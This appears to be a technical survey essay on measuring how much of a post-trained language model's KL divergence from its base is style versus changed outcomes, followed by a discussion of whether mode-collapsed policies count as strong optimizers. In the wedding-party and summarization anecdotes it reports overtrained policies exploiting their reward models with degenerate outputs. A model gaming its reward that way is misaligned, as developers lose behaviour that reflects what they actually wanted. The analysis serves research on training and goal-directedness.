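Nobody yet knows how much of post-training divergence is style. No published study appears to divide a post-trained model's KL divergence from its base model, in nats, among layout, length, persona, sharpening and changes in outcome. The closest measurements suggest that SFT alters predictions throughout a response, that RLVR alters far fewer, and that a simple adjustment reproduces most of chat tuning's effect on the opening words. These results don't give a percentage for style, and some changes that look like style affect whether an answer is right.

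### Totals without a breakdown

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models. The median divergence is 0.40 bits (0.28 nats) per byte of text. The median is 0.95 bits per byte for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. These figures are totals and don't show what caused the divergence.

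In principle, dividing a total is easy. The KL divergence of a response is a sum over positions, so anyone who can label the positions can add up the nats under each label. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) does this for artificial languages. Each language comes from an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it produces symbols. The symbols so far determine the machine's state, so the divergence between the automaton $A$ and a language model $\theta$ splits exactly by state:

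$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\theta)=\sum_{q}\;\sum_{s\to q}P_A(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(A(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $q$ runs over the states, $s$ over the strings that lead to each state, and $P_A(s)$ is the probability that the automaton's output begins with $s$.

Chat responses have no predefined states, so someone has to decide which positions count as layout and which as reasoning, and a word such as "However" can belong to either. Liu, Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when training on tokens they called "neutral" still made the model safer.

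### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, avoided labelling tokens by limiting which part of the model could change. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers $f(x_t)$. The output layer then multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token. Chen and colleagues froze the earlier layers of a Llama-2 base model and trained only a correction to its matrix:

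$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,f(x_t)$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to minimize the KL divergence of the chat model from the corrected base model at each token. They call whatever the correction can learn *superficial knowledge*, because the frozen layers process the context exactly as before. The results for two model sizes were:

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: new output layer | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: new output layer | 13B: chat |
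|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harm rate | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

With both model sizes combined, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths, 78% of its gain in truthfulness and all of its measured gain in safety. Chen and colleagues also plotted KL divergence by position over 100 test samples. The gap between the base and chat models was widest in roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer brought the gap close to zero at those positions, but a gap remained at later ones.

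The 58% and 78% are shares of performance, and a share of the KL divergence could be very different. Suppose a chat model is 30 nats from its base model, with 12 nats in the opening and 18 spread over the rest. A new output layer that removed only the 12 nats would account for 40% of the divergence. It might recover none of the accuracy gain or all of it, depending on whether the opening led the model to work step by step. The share in nats would be

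$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}+\Delta W})}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})}$$

A researcher could estimate this by summing curves like those of Chen and colleagues over every position, as long as the chat model wrote the text.

One of their examples shows that a change may add little divergence even when it decides the answer. The question asked for the total cost of pastries worth $204, $160 and $330. The base model added three unit prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it set out the right steps but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. At the first digit of that total, the base model's top choice was 8 and the chat model's was 6. If the base model gave "6" a probability of 0.2 and the chat model gave it a probability of 1, that digit would add only 1.6 nats, compared with 9.2 for the invented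 greeting.

A change to the output layer can also change more than style. Suppose one of the numbers in $f(x_t)$ is 1 when the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. A correction that adds 8 times this number to the score of a refusal's first word multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^8$, or about 3,000, on harmful requests only. If the base model refused 2% of them, the corrected model would refuse 98%. The frozen layers already encoded whether a request was harmful, and the correction to the output layer made refusal depend on it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $\Delta W$ has about 131 million adjustable numbers, enough for many such rules.

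Conversely, some stylistic habits may need the earlier layers. For example, a model has to keep track of its introduction to end an answer with a summary that matches it. The output-layer result measures how much of the chat model's behavior the base model can produce by reading out its existing computations differently, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on style.

### Few positions change under RLVR

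In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba asked how many of a model's predictions reinforcement learning changes. They studied two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits. The trained models answered AIME 2024 math problems, and the team compared their predictions with the base model's at every position.

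They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It averages the two distributions, measures each one's KL divergence from that average, and takes the mean of the two values. The result doesn't depend on which model comes first, and it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the results.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose again slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

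A divergence near zero by this measure isn't always near zero in KL, because the team first applied top-p truncation to both distributions, with $p$ at 0.7, which can hide sharpening. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.72, and training raises this to 0.99 while keeping the other tokens in proportion. Truncation reduces both distributions to that one token, so the measured divergence is zero, although the KL divergence is 0.28 nats. When the team repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions, most positions still showed almost no change, so truncation doesn't explain the overall pattern.

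Where predictions changed, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

The words alone were a poor guide to what had changed. High-divergence tokens included common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations. "The" was among the most frequent of these, yet divergence was low in most places where the model wrote it. Sorting the nats by word would therefore put a token in the same category whether or not it mattered in context.

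### Swapping tokens to see what they do

The Qwen team then tested whether the high-divergence positions mattered. In the forward test, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied those tokens. The counts below leave out swaps in which both models chose the same token:

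| Method and test | Tokens from the trained model | Base model's accuracy | Tokens from the base model | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
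| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

A small fraction of the trained model's tokens was enough to produce the whole gain in accuracy, and replacing a similar fraction was enough to erase it. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on a single word. The trained model chose both the positions and the tokens, but it was the same size as the base model, so greater scale can't explain the improvement. These results are consistent with Shen and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which well-placed tokens helped more than a larger number of random ones.

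Most of the tokens the base model supplied were plausible, and some would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but they still made the reasoning go wrong. Small or scattered divergence, or a change that reads like rewording, is therefore not proof that the difference is stylistic.

In the forward test, the base model chose the tokens at more than 90% of positions, and accuracy still reached the trained model's level. Any divergence at those positions was therefore unnecessary for the gain. It could still be sizeable, because *Sparse but Critical* proves only that, with a KL threshold, the remaining divergence is at most the threshold times the number of unswapped positions. A threshold of 0.01 nats and 950 such positions would allow up to 9.5 nats. Measuring the remaining divergence would give a direct estimate of how much isn't needed for the accuracy gain.

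### SFT moves more of the text

The Qwen team also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. SFT changed far more token positions than DAPO did, the divergence stayed high throughout the response, and the model more often favored tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. But the two methods used different training data, which could explain part of the difference.

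Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with SFT and with reinforcement learning. SFT used correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, while reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. SFT produced a much larger KL divergence on both reasoning and other tasks. For two example queries, SFT shifted 390 and 158 tokens, while reinforcement learning shifted about 15 and 14.

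SFT's additional divergence brought no advantage in mathematics. The average score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. If the outcome is whether an answer is correct, most of SFT's additional divergence must therefore be in how the model writes its right and wrong answers rather than in how often it is right.

Not all of that is harmless style. On tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, SFT cut the average score from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%. Some of the drop could come from answers in a form the scorer didn't accept, but a user who asked for a particular format would still notice.

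The methods differ because SFT trains the model to imitate every token in the example, including the teacher's greetings, connectives and line breaks. Reinforcement learning gives no consistent push to wording unrelated to the reward, although that wording can still drift. *SRFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mainly changes tokens where the model is uncertain, and that performance stayed about the same without the training signal at confident positions. The Qwen team found that DAPO also overturned some confident predictions, so this selectivity depends on the algorithm.

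The token ranks in *The Imitation Game* show the same gap. After SFT, 78.9% of the trained model's tokens were the starting model's top choice, 15.6% ranked second or third, and 5.5% ranked lower. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The words that shifted under SFT included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which the paper links to the phrasing of the training data. Under GRPO they included "count", "sum" and "operation". For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both methods raised the average mathematics score from 66.7% to about 69%. The two methods again used different mixtures of data, so the difference in ranks can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

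One of the paper's training runs also allows a rough calculation in nats. Over 190 steps of GRPO, the average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.81, the average response grew from about 850 tokens to 1,330, and the reported KL from the reference stayed below 0.004. If the reward is the share of correct answers, the outcome KL is at least

$$0.81\ln\frac{0.81}{0.61}+0.19\ln\frac{0.19}{0.39}\approx 0.09\text{ nats}$$

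The KL of a whole response can't be smaller than its outcome KL, so 0.004 must be an average per token. Over 1,330 tokens, that gives a total below about 5.3 nats, and outcome KL makes up at least 1.7% of it. The true share could be far higher, because the average reward doesn't show larger changes on individual problems.

### Divergence on true and false claims

Another test for targeted change is whether a model changes most where it needed correcting. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. They used probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to find doubtful claims in its answers. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and other probes supplied most of the reward for its response.

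They later compared ordinary long answers from the original and trained models. The trained model made about 10% fewer unsupported claims, although the total number of claims per answer stayed at about 63. A judge model preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, so their overall quality had hardly changed. The average KL per token was:

| Who wrote the text | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
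|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

In each row, the model that wrote the text is the first argument of the KL divergence. The divergence was 24% to 31% higher on unsupported claims, although the paper's main text gives the gap as 10–20%. The values varied widely between answers, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012.

The gap may be a sign of targeted change, as Prasad and colleagues interpret it. It could also come from a general change, because models tend to be less certain when they invent a name or a date, and the same change can produce more KL where predictions are uncertain. Comparing supported and unsupported claims with similar entropy would help separate these explanations.

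Even if the gap is real, most of the divergence on claims falls on text that was already accurate, assuming supported and false claims are similar in length. Roughly three-quarters or more of the claims were supported, and their KL per token was only moderately lower. The divergence on these claims could be a mix of greater confidence in true statements, changes in wording, and side effects of training on corrections.

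### The evidence by type of training

These results fit together only loosely, because almost every study uses a different measure:

| Training | What the study measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF, Llama-2-7b chat | Tokens outside the base model's top three | 7.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| SFT and RLHF, Llama-2 chat | Share of the gain from a new output layer | Maths 58%, truthfulness 78%, safety 100% | Chen and colleagues |
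| SFT on reasoning | Tokens outside the starting model's top three | 5.5% | *The Imitation Game* |
| RLVR with GRPO | Tokens outside the starting model's top three | 0.2% | *The Imitation Game* |
| RLVR with SimpleRL | Positions with almost no change | Over 98% | *Sparse but Critical* |
| RLVR with DAPO | Positions with almost no change | Over 83% | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Reinforcement learning for factuality | KL per token on the trained model's supported and unsupported claims | 0.015 and 0.019 nats | Prasad and colleagues |

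The case that style accounts for a large share of the divergence is strongest for SFT on another model's text, which produced much more divergence than reinforcement learning but no higher accuracy. The case is weaker for RLVR, because it changes fewer positions and the gain in accuracy comes from the ones that change most. But nobody has shown that these positions also account for most of the divergence.

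The largest gap in the evidence concerns preference tuning. Lambert describes it as the stage that mostly changes style, but none of these studies separates the effects of DPO or RLHF from those of the SFT before it. Karouzos and colleagues did separate the stages of Olmo 3, but they measured variety instead of KL.

### A test that would divide the nats

A better test would combine three adjustments to the reference model: a lower temperature, a prompt that matches the policy's layout, and a chance of stopping that gives answers of similar length. Each one should reduce the policy's divergence from the reference. The size of the fall is

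$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}'(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}'$ is the adjusted reference. The policy's own probabilities cancel, so the researcher needs only samples from the policy and their probabilities under the two versions of the reference.

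At each stage, the researcher would also measure how often the adjusted reference succeeds. Here is an invented example in which the policy answers 80% of problems correctly:

| Reference model | Policy's KL from it | Its accuracy | Outcome KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 nats | 30% | 0.53 nats |
| Lower temperature | 31 nats | 45% | 0.26 nats |
| Matching layout as well | 17 nats | 60% | 0.09 nats |
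| Matching length as well | 15 nats | 60% | 0.09 nats |

In this example, adjusting the reference model's temperature, layout and length accounts for 25 of the 40 nats of divergence. But these adjustments also double the reference's accuracy, so not all 25 nats are irrelevant to the outcome. Only matching length, which accounts for 2 nats, leaves accuracy unchanged.

The order of the adjustments matters. A styled opening narrows a base model's later choices, so lowering the temperature would probably account for less of the divergence if the layout came first. Three adjustments have only six orders, so the researcher could average over them. The researcher should also choose the temperature, prompt and stopping rule on a separate set of problems, because otherwise the adjustments might fit chance features of the test set.

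Token swapping could then test what the divergence at particular positions does. Choose a set of positions $S$, such as the start of each line. Let the reference model supply the tokens there while the policy writes everything else, and call the resulting mixture $\pi_S$. Because the mixture and the policy differ only at those positions, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

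The right-hand side equals the part of the policy's total divergence that falls on those positions. The equation holds only if the rule that picks the positions depends on nothing but the text before each one, as the automaton's states do. "The start of a sentence" qualifies, but "wherever the policy wrote 'However'" doesn't, because it depends on the token at that position.

Suppose line starts account for 10 of the policy's 40 nats of divergence and sentence openings account for 6. If swapping tokens at line starts leaves accuracy at 80%, the policy doesn't need those 10 nats to get the right answers. If swapping tokens at sentence openings cuts accuracy to 45%, those 6 nats matter more. The researcher should also swap tokens at other positions with similar entropy, to check that the drop doesn't come from interrupting the policy's text. Swapping in both directions, as the Qwen team did,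 would also help. A policy can sometimes recover from a swapped token by changing what it writes next, so a swap with no effect doesn't prove that the original token didn't matter.

Researchers would need to repeat all of this for other outcomes, such as refusal, factual accuracy and flattery. With Olmo 3's public checkpoints, they could run the test after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, using the same base model as the reference each time.

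## Should a mode-collapsed policy count as a strong optimizer?

Whether a mode-collapsed policy counts as a strong optimizer depends on the goal it is judged against. Many people think of strong optimization as hitting a narrow target, and a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time does hit one. But if researchers infer the goal from those answers, any fixed habit looks like a perfect success. If they name the goal before looking at the answers, the policy may turn out to be a strong optimizer or a useless one.

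### Optimization power needs a preference ordering

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure with two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure of how common each outcome would be without optimization. The forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution $p$ for this second ingredient. The *optimization power* of an outcome $x$ is then

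$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2 P_p(\text{an outcome at least as good as }x)$$

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, achieving the second-best one takes 2 bits of optimization power, because the default process does at least that well a quarter of the time. For a language model, the reference model is an obvious choice of default.

KL divergence depends on the two distributions but not on how outcomes are ranked. If a policy always produces the best outcome and the ranking is then reversed, that outcome becomes the worst. The policy's optimization power falls to zero, but its KL divergence from the reference model stays the same.

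Optimization power and KL differ even for best-of-n sampling, where the scorer supplies the ordering. The winning draft's average optimization power is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ nats. For $n=16$, that is 3.4 nats, while the KL is 1.8 nats. A single random draft averages 1 nat because some drafts rank high by luck, so the right baseline for a policy's average is the default's average, not zero.

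### What does always answering "97" achieve?

Suppose a user asks for a random number from 1 to 100. The reference model gives each number 1% of the time, and the policy always answers 97. Its optimization power depends entirely on the goal:

| Goal | Reference answers at least as good as 97 | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Say 97 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| Say a large number | 4% | 4.6 bits |
| Say a small number | 97% | 0.04 bits |
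| Say an even number | 100% | 0 bits |

The user presumably wanted an unpredictable number. A ranking of single answers can't express that goal, so the outcome has to be a batch of answers, perhaps ten, ranked by how many are different. The reference gives ten different numbers 63% of the time. The policy gives the same number all ten times, which is the worst possible result, so its optimization power is again 0 bits. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't penalize this failure, because 97 on its own is as good an answer as any other.

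As with the fixed greeting, the policy's KL divergence is the negative log of its answer's probability under the reference, which is also 6.6 bits (4.6 nats). Under any ordering, the answers "at least as good" include the answer itself, so optimization power can't exceed the KL. The two are equal when the ordering ranks that answer above all others. The KL of a fully collapsed policy is therefore the highest optimization power it can have for any goal.

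The real case was less extreme. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the forum post that drew attention to the number 97, found that text-davinci-002 gave its favorite number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, depending on the prompt. When the range was 0 to 100, the favorite was usually 97, 33 or 42. With prompts about rolling a fair die, it was the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, the probabilities were fairly even. A model with the goal of saying 97 should have favored 97 in these settings too. Its answers look more like separate habits tied to particular kinds of prompt.

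### Goals inferred from behavior

Yudkowsky anticipates this problem with the example of a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. He would attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the whole description of the system, including the description of the goal.

The "97" policy fails this test. Listing ten of its answers takes 66 bits if every number is equally likely. The description "it always answers 97" takes 6.6 bits to specify the number and then predicts every answer. The description "it is a capable agent whose goal is to say 97" takes the same 6.6 bits, plus the bits needed to describe a capable agent. Collecting more answers wouldn't favor the agent description, since both descriptions predict them equally well.

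Attributing a goal to a system is useful when it lets us predict the result better than we can predict the steps that lead there. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will win.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to avoid these trivial goals. One is to penalize complicated goals, but this wouldn't exclude "say 97", which is very simple. The other is to require that the goal concern something other than the system's own actions, which does exclude "say 97". For a chatbot, the goal could concern whether a program passes its tests or whether a user buys a product.

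### Choosing the default

An ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses numerical utilities. One attempt measures what share of the default's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a catastrophe with zero probability can push any result's score toward zero, because nearly all of the utility then comes from avoiding the catastrophe. The post doesn't find a satisfactory replacement.

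In the comments, one reader objects that the default distribution describes an observer's uncertainty. Someone who knew exactly what an optimizer would do wouldn't be surprised by the result, so the measure would seem to assign the optimizer no optimization power. A reply uses the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room represents 11 bits of optimization power. This is true even if the observer is certain the robot will succeed, because the probability is for a room without the robot. A controlled experiment could measure that probability by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot.

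Researchers can easily run that experiment with language models by sampling both models on the same prompts. The choice of reference matters here, as it does for KL. If an SFT model already outputs 97 in 60% of responses, a policy that always outputs 97 scores 0.7 bits against that model for the goal of outputting 97, instead of 6.6.

Another commenter objects that the measure depends only on the result, not on how hard it was to achieve. Someone who presses a button that creates the best possible world scores far higher than someone who presses the button beside it and gets a taco, although the two actions are equally easy. Likewise, a policy that opens a lock with a memorized six-digit code scores the same as one that works the code out from clues, because both achieve a one-in-a-million result, or 20 bits.

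### Low entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient

Optimizing for a goal gives no reason to favor one of several equally good answers. Suppose an agent starts in one corner of an open five-by-five grid and must reach the opposite corner in eight moves. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves up, down, left or right, 70 succeed. If the default picks a sequence at random, reaching the corner takes 9.9 bits of optimization power.

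One policy always takes the same successful route, and another chooses evenly among all 70 successful routes. Both reach the corner every time, so they have equal optimization power. But the fixed policy has zero entropy and a KL of 16 bits from the default, while the varied one has 6.1 bits of entropy and a KL of 9.9 bits. The fixed policy's extra 6.1 bits of divergence don't improve its success rate.

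*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same allowance in its grid tests, where the ideal policy spreads its probability evenly over equally good moves. Some goals even require high entropy. In repeated games of rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, the safest strategy is to choose at random, giving each option equal probability.

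Low entropy isn't sufficient either, as the "97" policy shows. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested this more directly. Agents chose among six actions, such as picking an option, vetoing it or deferring, and the right action depended on information in the prompt, such as a reason or an earlier commitment. One control chose each action as often as the agent did, but without seeing that information. Its choices therefore had about the same overall entropy, but its accuracy was 59 percentage points lower on average across four models.

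When Jia also removed only the deciding information from the prompts of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. In a more realistic test, models had to find which file in a software project needed a fix. A predictor based on action entropy, confidence and several other features ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one 87.3% of the time. Adding a measure of whether the model's actions followed the relevant information raised this to 93.5%. Jia doesn't claim that these models are agents with goals. Using the right information is only part of pursuing a goal, but a policy that always gives the same answer can't do that part.

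### The wedding-party policy

*Mysteries of mode collapse* retells the best case for counting a collapsed policy as a strong optimizer, an anecdote from former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. When they tested it on openings from a fiction dataset, every story ended up at a wedding party.

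Here the ordering existed before the behavior, because the developers had chosen positive sentiment as the reward. If the reward model ranked the wedding stories above 99.9% of the reference model's stories, the policy's optimization power was about 10 bits by that ordering. The policy scored well by collapsing onto weddings. It also reached them from many different starting points, usually through transitions that made sense, though in at least one case it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

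This counts as strong optimization for the reward model's score, which may have little to do with what the developers wanted. Another overtrained OpenAI policy, which summarized forum posts, settled into a fixed template with misspellings such as "postponees". Its summaries may have ranked very high by the reward model's scores, but few human readers would have put them near the top.

Reaching the same ending from different starting points is weaker evidence of strong optimization than it looks. *Mysteries of mode collapse* asks text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", and the model replies that there is no single answer and ends by leaving the question to the individual. The post then inserts a strange sentence about people mistaking shadows for substance and lets the model continue. The model adjusts to the new sentence but closes with exactly the same words. After a further edit, it breaks from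 the pattern and says that bugs are probably real.

A learned template for ending such answers would explain this return without any goal. The wedding stories could have a similar explanation, since a habit of moving each scene a little closer to a celebration would lead to one from almost any opening. A better test would block the usual route. The post predicts that the wedding policy would use section breaks more often when the opening offered no short, plausible route to a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate this.

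### What happens when the goal changes?

The case against counting a mode-collapsed policy as a strong optimizer is that it may keep producing a memorized response after that response has stopped being useful. Psychologists tell goals from habits in animals by checking whether a behavior persists in this way. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that an animal chooses a goal-directed action for the outcome it expects, while a cue triggers a habit regardless of the outcome's current value.

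*Outcome devaluation* distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits by reducing the outcome's value after the animal has learned the action. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavored drink. Before each test, they drank freely for 45 minutes, either the flavor they had earned in training or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, whereas mice acting from habit would have kept pressing.

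*Contingency degradation* makes the action unnecessary without changing the reward's value. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the animal starts to receive the same reward whether or not it presses the lever. A goal-directed animal then presses less often. Extensive training makes habits more likely, according to *Predictive representations* (2024).

Researchers could run a similar test on a language model agent. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* suggests training an agent on rewards, then either setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The wedding policy would need the second version because it doesn't receive a score while it writes. If the developers changed the reward model without further training, the policy's stories would stay the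 same even if it were pursuing positive sentiment.

Telling the model creates another problem, because a chat model that stops saying 97 when a user asks it to could just be following instructions, which post-training also teaches. According to the paper, a simple task can be solved in many ways, so researchers also need to intervene on the agent to learn which mechanism it uses.

Arghal and colleagues ran a test close to contingency degradation on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made 75% of its suboptimal moves toward the key. The model mostly stopped collecting the key when doing so no longer served the goal, but some of its key-collecting seems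 to have been a response to the key itself.

They also reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start and goal squares. None of these changes significantly affected performance. A policy that had memorized a fixed sequence of moves would have failed most of these grids, so this result is better evidence of goal-directed behavior than low entropy on the original grids would be.

### A measure that starts with the goal

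MacDermott and colleagues turn some of these ideas into a formula, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It asks how well a goal predicts a policy's actions, compared with a guess that all actions are equally likely. For a single decision with utility function $U$, the prediction is a policy $\pi_\beta$ that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more often. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

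$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\beta}}{\pi_{\mathrm{unif}}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{unif}})-\min_{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\beta})$$

The right-hand side expresses MEG as the policy's KL divergence from random behavior, minus the part that the goal can't explain.

Their running example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each half of the time. The first two rows below are their figures. The third row applies the same formula to a mouse that always turns left, which is the equivalent of always answering 97:

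| Mouse | Entropy | KL from random | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.50 nats | 0.19 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 nats | 0 |

Two of the mice have the same entropy and the same divergence from random behavior, but only one gets all the cheese. The mouse that always turns left would also score 0.69 if the researcher chose "be on the left" as the goal, so the researcher still has to fix the goal first. MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too.

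MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid world with a goal region and a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into a policy, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, optimal policies scored lower for the true goal, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the goal that best fit the behavior. The policies always went to the nearest goal square, so they looked strongly directed at that square alone, a narrower goal than the real one.

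"Measuring Goal-Directedness" does not recommend applying MEG to a language model's own text. If the set of possible goals is broad enough, it includes the trivial goal of doing whatever the policy already does, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, and may be impractical at large scale.

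Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random is as likely to get cheese as one that does anything else, so its behavior can't show whether it wants cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

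The wedding policy raises the same question, because the stories it wrote fit a goal of weddings, celebrations or positive sentiment. An opening about a joyful retirement party could help distinguish these goals, since only the wedding goal would require a change of subject. This test doesn't answer Rajcic and Søgaard's wider objection, but scoring policies on a stated goal in a stated setting can still show that one adapts better than another.

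A failure to reach a goal can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates what a model can do on separate tasks, then checks how fully it uses those abilities when pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could, in theory, solve some of the problems they describe. Under this method, a policy could give very consistent answers and still make little use of its abilities.

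### Narrowing more than the goal requires

In 2024, an independent researcher tested whether the loss of entropy could reveal the wrong goal. The experiment used transformers with 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. Each model wrote every other number in a sequence, and a fixed rule with a little randomness produced the rest. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when the rule's next number fell in a target set.

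The researcher measured optimization as how far the entropy of the rule's numbers fell below its level in runs where the model's choices were randomized. If a model has no preference among successful numbers or among failures, its success rate predicts this fall. When all numbers are equally likely by default, the prediction equals the outcome KL.

For example, suppose there are 16 possible numbers and four count as successes. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time, spread evenly over the four, lowers entropy by 0.95 nats. A policy that succeeds just as often but always with the same number lowers it by 2.20 nats. The extra 1.25 nats come from narrowing that the goal didn't require.

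Most of the models stayed close to the prediction for the target they had been trained on. When the researcher scored them against other targets, some succeeded more often than similar-sized models trained for those targets, but their entropy had fallen much further than their success rates predicted. The researcher could not have found this mismatch from the success rates alone.

The method works only for goals with a clear pass or fail. It also assumes that all numbers are equally likely, which was only approximately true, since some models fell below the theoretical minimum. When a model narrows its answers more than its goal requires, the method doesn't identify the cause. The model could have a narrower goal, or training could have made one successful answer a habit.

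### Direct and amortized optimization

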